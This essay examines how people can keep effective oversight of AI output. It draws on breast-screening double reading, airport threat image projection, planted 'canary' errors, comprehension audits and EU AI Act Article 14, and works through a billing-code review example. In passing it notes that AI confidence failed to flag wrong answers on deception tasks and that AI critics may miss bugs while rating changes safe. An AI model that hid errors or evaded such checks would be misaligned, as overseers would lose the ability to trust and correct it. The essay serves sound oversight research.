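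*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared blind and unblinded second readings using records from 1.1 million women in England. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman after her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they could not. When the first reader saw no problem, the second reader recalled about 2.3% of women whether blinded or not. Seeing the first reader's decision therefore influenced second readers only when that decision was to recall. This may be because first readers pass about 95% of women, so seeing another pass gives the second reader very little information.

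The extra agreement matters because it keeps cases from reaching the third reader. Even so, blinding made no clear difference to the number of cancers found. Women were slightly less likely to be recalled when the second reader was blind (3.96% compared with 4.16%), but blinding may not have caused all of this difference. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blind, and what the second reader saw could not have affected them, so centres that used blinding probably differed in other ways.

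*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) measured what a second reader adds when they can't see the first reader's judgment. Among 99,013 Dutch mammograms, the first reader found 616 cancers and the second found another 82. Six more came to light through the staff who took the images, and doctors diagnosed another 162 before the next screening. Of these 866 cancers, the first reader found 71%, and the second found 33% of the remaining 250.

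Both readers came from the same team of 13 radiologists, so the second was presumably about as able as the first. The lower figure suggests that cancers one radiologist misses are also hard for another, even when neither can influence the other. The figure probably understates the second reader's ability, because some of the 162 later cancers may not have been visible at screening. In finding the additional cancers, the second reader also recalled 530 women who did not have cancer, or 6.5 for each extra cancer found, compared with 3.8 for each cancer the first reader found. Coolen and colleagues caution that radiologists might read differently without a second reader as a safety net.

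### Cases the AI did not flag

Few organisations can afford to have people read everything an AI monitor passes, but they can review a random sample. The reviewer should receive these cases mixed with flagged ones, without knowing which are which, and judge each before learning what the monitor decided. Otherwise she may take the absence of a flag as evidence that the case is safe.

The sample of cases people review should be random because an AI's confidence may not show where it is weak. Sending people the cases on which the AI is least confident seems more efficient, and it worked for fact-checking at DeepMind. But on the deception tasks in Xu and colleagues' study, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

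If reviewers examine n random cases and find nothing wrong, the organisation can be 95% confident that the share of bad cases is below about 3/n. This assumes that the reviewers recognise every bad case. If they recognise only a share h of them, the limit becomes

3 / (n × h)

If reviewers find no problems in 300 actions that a monitor passed, the upper limit on its rate of bad passes is 1% when the reviewers are perfect, but 2% when they recognise only half of the problems. At 2%, a monitor that passes 10,000 actions a day could be letting through as many as 200 bad ones.

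Random review can therefore measure how often the monitor misses errors, but it will not catch most of them. Reviewing one passed case in 20 will find at most about 5% of what the monitor missed. The result is most useful for what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, in which people study a system's behaviour across many cases and redesign or retrain it, rather than correcting single outputs. The work is dull because nearly every case will be fine, so reviewers' attention may drift unless the organisation plants some errors.

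### A protocol for one code change

These safeguards can work together on the billing change described earlier, which divided every monthly price by 30 and paid some refunds twice when the payment service was slow. The times below are illustrative estimates for an engineer who knows the billing system.

| Step | Time | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Using only the original request, the engineer lists what could go wrong and works out some refunds by hand | 15 min | Failures that she does not think of |
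| 2. She reads the code with the AI critique hidden, then records her findings and a verdict | 40 min | Bugs that she lacks the skill to recognise |
| 3. She runs the code with a slow test version of the payment service and compares the refunds with her own figures | 20 min | Conditions that the test does not create |
| 4. She opens the critique, looks at the evidence before any verdict, and settles disagreements with a test or a colleague | 15 min | Errors that neither she nor the AI noticed |
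| 5. An engineer from another team reads the payment files without seeing either verdict | 25 min | Mistakes that both engineers find hard to see |

The AI writes its critique without access to the engineer's notes. Steps 1, 3 and 5 mainly protect independence, step 2 protects both attention and independence, and step 4 makes sure the AI's help is not wasted.

Simple cases are enough for the hand calculations in step 1. A customer who paid €28 for February and cancels with 14 days left should get €14 back, but the code would pay €13.07. Ten customers who each paid €30 for a 30-day month and cancel with 15 days left should get €150 in total. If the slow service causes two of them to be refunded twice, the code pays out €180. The engineer can see from the total that something is wrong, even if she read the faulty line in step 2 without noticing the problem.

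A bad change could still pass the protocol if everyone relied on the same false assumption. For example, the test version of the payment service might reject repeated requests while the real service accepts them. Step 3 would then show the correct total, and both engineers might conclude that repeated requests are harmless. Only someone who checked how the real service behaves would find the problem.

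The five steps take 115 minutes per change, so a team that receives 20 changes a day would need more than 38 hours of engineers' time a day to review them all this way. The team could reserve the steps for changes that move money, delete data or alter permissions. It should select changes by the parts of the system they touch, not by the AI's risk rating, because an AI that misses a bug will probably also rate the change as safe.

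If two changes a day meet that standard and the team adds one chosen at random from the other 18, the work takes just under six hours. The remaining 17 changes get only an AI review. If the random reviews found no serious bug in 60 working days, the team could be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of the lower-risk changes contain a serious bug that its engineers would recognise.

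## How can an organization keep its reviewers' skill and test it?

An engineer who follows every step of a careful review can still miss a bug she no longer knows how to recognise. Preserving that knowledge takes months of practice and testing, which her organisation has to schedule and pay for. Airports have long tested their staff with planted errors, and laboratory experiments support some kinds of training. Most measures researchers now propose for people who oversee AI are still untested.

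### False threats in real luggage

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites a simulated baggage check in which people's miss rate was four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when 50% did. Airport screeners have this problem because almost no passenger carries a bomb. The problem will grow for reviewers of AI output if AI makes fewer errors.

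Many airports use threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they suspect a prohibited item, and the screen immediately shows whether the item was projected. The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose detection rate falls below a threshold.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to take real prohibited items through security. Screeners found 79% of these items. A screener whose projection score was one standard deviation above average had nearly 50% better odds of passing a covert test, which would raise a 79% chance to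 about 85%. The scores therefore help identify screeners who are good at finding threats. But screeners did better on projected items than on smuggled ones, so the scores overstate how many real threats they find.

Projected threats can also show when attention fades. CASRA (2018), a security research centre in Zurich, describes a study in which screeners' detection fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, screeners usually changed position about every 20 minutes. Reading code is less monotonous than watching luggage, so a software company would need to measure its own reviewers before copying that schedule.

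### Does testing people also help them?

Planted errors might improve detection directly, by making errors seem more common. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared on 10% of ordinary screens. When the researchers mixed in 50 screens that always contained a T, and showed the students afterwards where it was, the students found the T more often and did not raise more false alarms.

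In a second experiment, students searched for either a T or an O. When all the extra screens contained the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested that this was because students looked first at items resembling the letter that appeared most often on the extra screens, while inspecting about as many items as before. A company that planted only arithmetic mistakes might therefore make its engineers better at finding arithmetic mistakes but no more likely to notice a double refund.

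Chen and Howe had hoped to show that planted cases could replace the second reader in breast screening. In their experiments, only one person initially read each image, and the time saved was used to read extra images that always contained a target. This raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. With simulated tumours, people found more targets than under double reading but also raised more false alarms, so there was no convincing sign that they had become better at telling tumours from harmless spots. Chen and Howe decided not to recommend a clinical trial.

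A study with only seven pairs of initial readers could easily have missed a moderate benefit. More false alarms may also be acceptable where a missed error would do serious harm. But planted errors take up time that could go to a second review, which may be more useful.

### Planting errors in AI output

Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors, which they call canaries, in AI agents' output. A reviewer who misses them would get a break, a different task or more training. OpenAI has inserted bugs and Anthropic has inserted dangerous commands in experiments, which shows that the method is feasible in that setting, but its use in everyday work is still a proposal.

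At the billing company, a test coordinator could put a bug that caused a past incident into a copy of an AI-written change and send the copy to a reviewer through the usual queue. The AI critic would review the copy like any other change. Software would stop the copy from reaching customers whatever the reviewer decided, and she would be told about the planted bug as soon as she recorded her verdict.

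The coordinator should score the errors that the critic missed separately, because the reviewer's results on those errors show how much she adds to the AI. The test also needs some correct code changes, or the reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Attaching a false criticism to a few of them would show whether she "fixes" code that was already correct. Buser and colleagues did not measure false alarms, so some screeners in their study may have scored well simply by flagging more bags as suspicious.

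### What 50 planted errors can show

Suppose that a reviewer catches 30 of 50 planted errors. Her catch rate is 60%, with a standard error of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.069

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 14 percentage points, so her true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 74%. If she caught 24 of the next 50, the fall from 60% to 48% could easily be due to chance. The table shows how large a drop in her true rate a second test of the same size would have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level.

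| Planted errors in each test | Margin of error on a score of 60% | Fall that the second test would probably detect |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±14 points | 28 points |
| 100 | ±10 points | 20 points |
| 200 | ±7 points | 14 points |
| 400 | ±5 points | 10 points |

If a reviewer takes two tests with 50 errors each, an organization can reliably detect only a large drop in the share of errors the reviewer catches, from 60% to about 32%. Detecting a 10-point drop takes about 400 errors in each test. Eight reviewers could reach that total by checking 50 errors each, but their manager would learn only that the team had declined, not which members had. The calculation assumes that the errors in both tests are equally hard to find.

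Airports have far more data. The average screener in the study by Buser and colleagues saw 345 projected threats every six months. It took roughly 100 threats per screener for the scores to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflected real differences and the rest was chance. Buser and colleagues advise a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for an individual, which took 159 to 324 threats per screener, depending on the period.

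If 3% of changes contain a planted error, an engineer who reviews ten changes a day would need about eight months to see 50 planted errors and well over a year to see 100. Planted errors are therefore better for judging a team or a review procedure than for judging one person.

### When reviewers recognise the tests

Reviewers can also learn to recognize a test. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta and colleagues (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 projected threats. The screeners judged that 34% looked wrong, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe or a gun placed implausibly on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of threats projected onto loose items in a tray but only 8% of those projected onto bags. A screener who learns to spot the fakes will score well without getting better at finding weapons.

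Scores at the airport in Buser and colleagues' study rose over the four years. The researchers could not tell whether the screeners had improved or had come to remember the images. The higher scores also made the test less informative. Once most screeners scored near the top, it took 189 threats instead of 93 to reach a reliability of 0.7. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

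Engineers might recognise a planted bug because a person wrote that line and AI wrote the rest of the file. Using real AI mistakes from the company's records would avoid this, and the coordinator could make sure no reviewer sees the same mistake twice.

Even realistic tests can lead reviewers to overlook real problems. Screeners who only see projected threats may assume that a bag is safe once the system shows that nothing was projected. An engineer might similarly dismiss a real bug as another exercise. Airports keep using covert tests partly for this reason. A software company could run a similar test by having an outsider submit a flawed change without using the testing system, with a senior manager ready to block its release.

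### When the score becomes the goal

Mitchell and colleagues suggest other signs of weakening oversight that a company could track. Reviewers might spend less time on each decision while approving just as much, disagree with the agent less often, or no longer ask for more information when the stakes rise. The researchers warn that collecting this data is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse it in performance evaluations.

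A measure tends to stop being useful once people have a reason to aim for it, an observation known as Goodhart's law. A reviewer whose manager tracks reading time can leave a file open without reading it, and one whose manager tracks disagreement can raise trivial objections. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to how well they detect fake threats projected onto X-ray images, which gives screeners a reason to study the fakes.

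Removing all accountability would probably do harm too. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. A company could hold reviewers responsible for their real decisions but show each reviewer's test score only to that reviewer and a trainer, and give managers the team's average. With 50 tests per person, an individual score is too uncertain to justify a penalty anyway.

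### Practice without AI

Aviation regulators have dealt with fading skill for longer than software companies have. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines to give pilots chances to fly by hand on ordinary flights when the workload was low. This addresses only part of the problem, because the pilots Casner and colleagues tested had more trouble with navigation and diagnosis than with hand-flying. The equivalent skills for a reviewer are finding and explaining faults. Writing code by hand may help maintain those skills, but it is different from practicing them.

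Mitchell and colleagues propose that people regularly do their task without AI, and that organisations rotate them between assisted and unassisted work. If a reviewer works half as fast without AI, one unaided day in every ten reduces her output by only about 5%. For those days, the company could choose changes that the AI has already reviewed and show her the AI's findings at the end, so that she gets feedback and the company gets a record of her unaided performance.

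Nobody has established how much practice is enough. American pilots who fly by instruments have to complete six instrument approaches, plus some holding and navigation tasks, every six months, but there is no reason to expect that figure to suit code review. Doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study did nearly half of their examinations without AI. If they lost skill because of the AI, even that much practice did not prevent the loss. They may instead have become less attentive, in which case more practice would have been the wrong remedy.

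An organisation would have to find the right amount of unaided work by experiment. It could assign two similar teams different amounts and test both without AI every six months, using enough planted errors to detect a difference worth acting on.

### Showing people how the aid fails

Letting people experience an aid's failures may work better than telling them it can fail, which was not enough in Skitka and colleagues' flight experiment. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, had 24 people run a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some encountered wrong diagnoses during training, while others only heard that they were possible. Those who had experienced failures later looked up significantly more of the information they needed to verify the aid's advice. People who followed wrong advice tended to have checked very little.

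This is direct evidence for a practical kind of training, but an experiment with 24 people cannot show whether the effect lasts for months at work. People who have seen an aid fail may also start to reject its good advice, so a company should measure how often they do.

In this training, code reviewers could study past changes for which the AI's critique was empty or wrong, then read an explanation of what it missed, so they would learn where the AI tends to fail. The company would need new examples whenever it changed the model. Otherwise reviewers would learn to look for mistakes the AI no longer makes and, judging by the experiments with letters, might get no better at finding the new ones.

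### Comprehension audits

Planted errors test whether reviewers notice faults. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed a different test, the comprehension audit, which checks whether staff at AI companies understand the AI-written research they have approved.

An audit covers one piece of work, such as an experiment and its conclusions or a change to the way the company trains its models, even if hundreds of agents contributed to it. The auditors, preferably from outside the company, first study the work without telling the people responsible. They then call in those who directed it and accepted its results, at short notice so that nobody can prepare. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, the staff explain the design, how the code behaves, how it can fail and why they made their main decisions. They can use AI to find and display files but not to answer questions. For each important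 aspect, at least one of them has to understand it. The staff do not have to explain a trained model's behavior beyond what the field understands.

Auditors examining the billing change might ask the engineer who approved it what happens when the payment service does not reply. If she approved the code because the critique listed no problems, she probably would not know, and her answer could expose the double refund.

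A team can pass, pass with conditions or fail. After a failure, the company has to pause the release of every system that depends on the team's work, even for internal use, until the team has fixed the gap, and an executive becomes responsible for the fix. After repeated failures, the unit would have its authority to release anything suspended and would have to withdraw affected releases. Teams can appeal, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. Individuals face no discipline, and a failure should not count against them in performance reviews.

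If a share f of the company's work would fail an audit, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With a failure rate of 10%, a company needs 22 audits for a 90% chance of finding at least one failure; with a rate of 5%, it needs 45. The share of poorly understood work may be higher than the failure rate, because articulate people can sometimes pass an audit without understanding their work. If half of the teams that did not understand their work passed anyway, a company where 10% of the work was poorly understood would need 45 audits, not 22.

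No company has tried the audits. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take three months, about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. They acknowledge that if the pilot found no gaps, staff could have understood their work or the audits could have missed the gaps. One way to tell which would be to include a few people who had deliberately not read the work, without telling the auditors.

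Auditors who depend on a company for income or access may also hesitate to fail its teams. Understanding a piece of work does not guarantee that the work is right. Sleipner's engineers could probably have explained every step of their flawed analysis, including why they left the skewed blocks in place.

### Time, authority and the law

A skilled reviewer can do little if she lacks the time to look or the power to act. Gaube and colleagues argue that overseers need enough understanding to recognise a problem and enough control to act on it, and that giving people responsibility without this control creates only an illusion of oversight. For example, the professor who correctly criticised the Nicoll Highway design understood the problem but could not stop the digging.

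Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers not benefit from approving the work, and that companies drop output targets that discourage scrutiny. In practice, a company could let a reviewer block a release. Anyone who overruled her would have to be outside the team that wants to ship it and give written reasons. The accidents in Singapore and Florida make these rules look sensible, but do not show how much the rules would improve AI oversight.

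The EU's AI Act makes part of this a legal duty. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

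These duties do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for eight listed categories of high-risk use, including hiring, but did not change the oversight duty (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Other high-risk systems, mainly AI built into regulated products, have until August 2028. The legal scholar Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only provide more time. Ordinary code review is not one of the listed categories, so the billing company would probably have no duty under Article 14.

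Where the article does apply, awareness of automation bias will probably offer only weak protection by itself, as the flight experiment and the DeepMind study suggest. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the Act does not specify well how much overseers must understand, and Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors they must catch. To find out whether a company's overseers are effective, a regulator could ask for their results on planted errors, along with the number of tests and the rate of false alarms.
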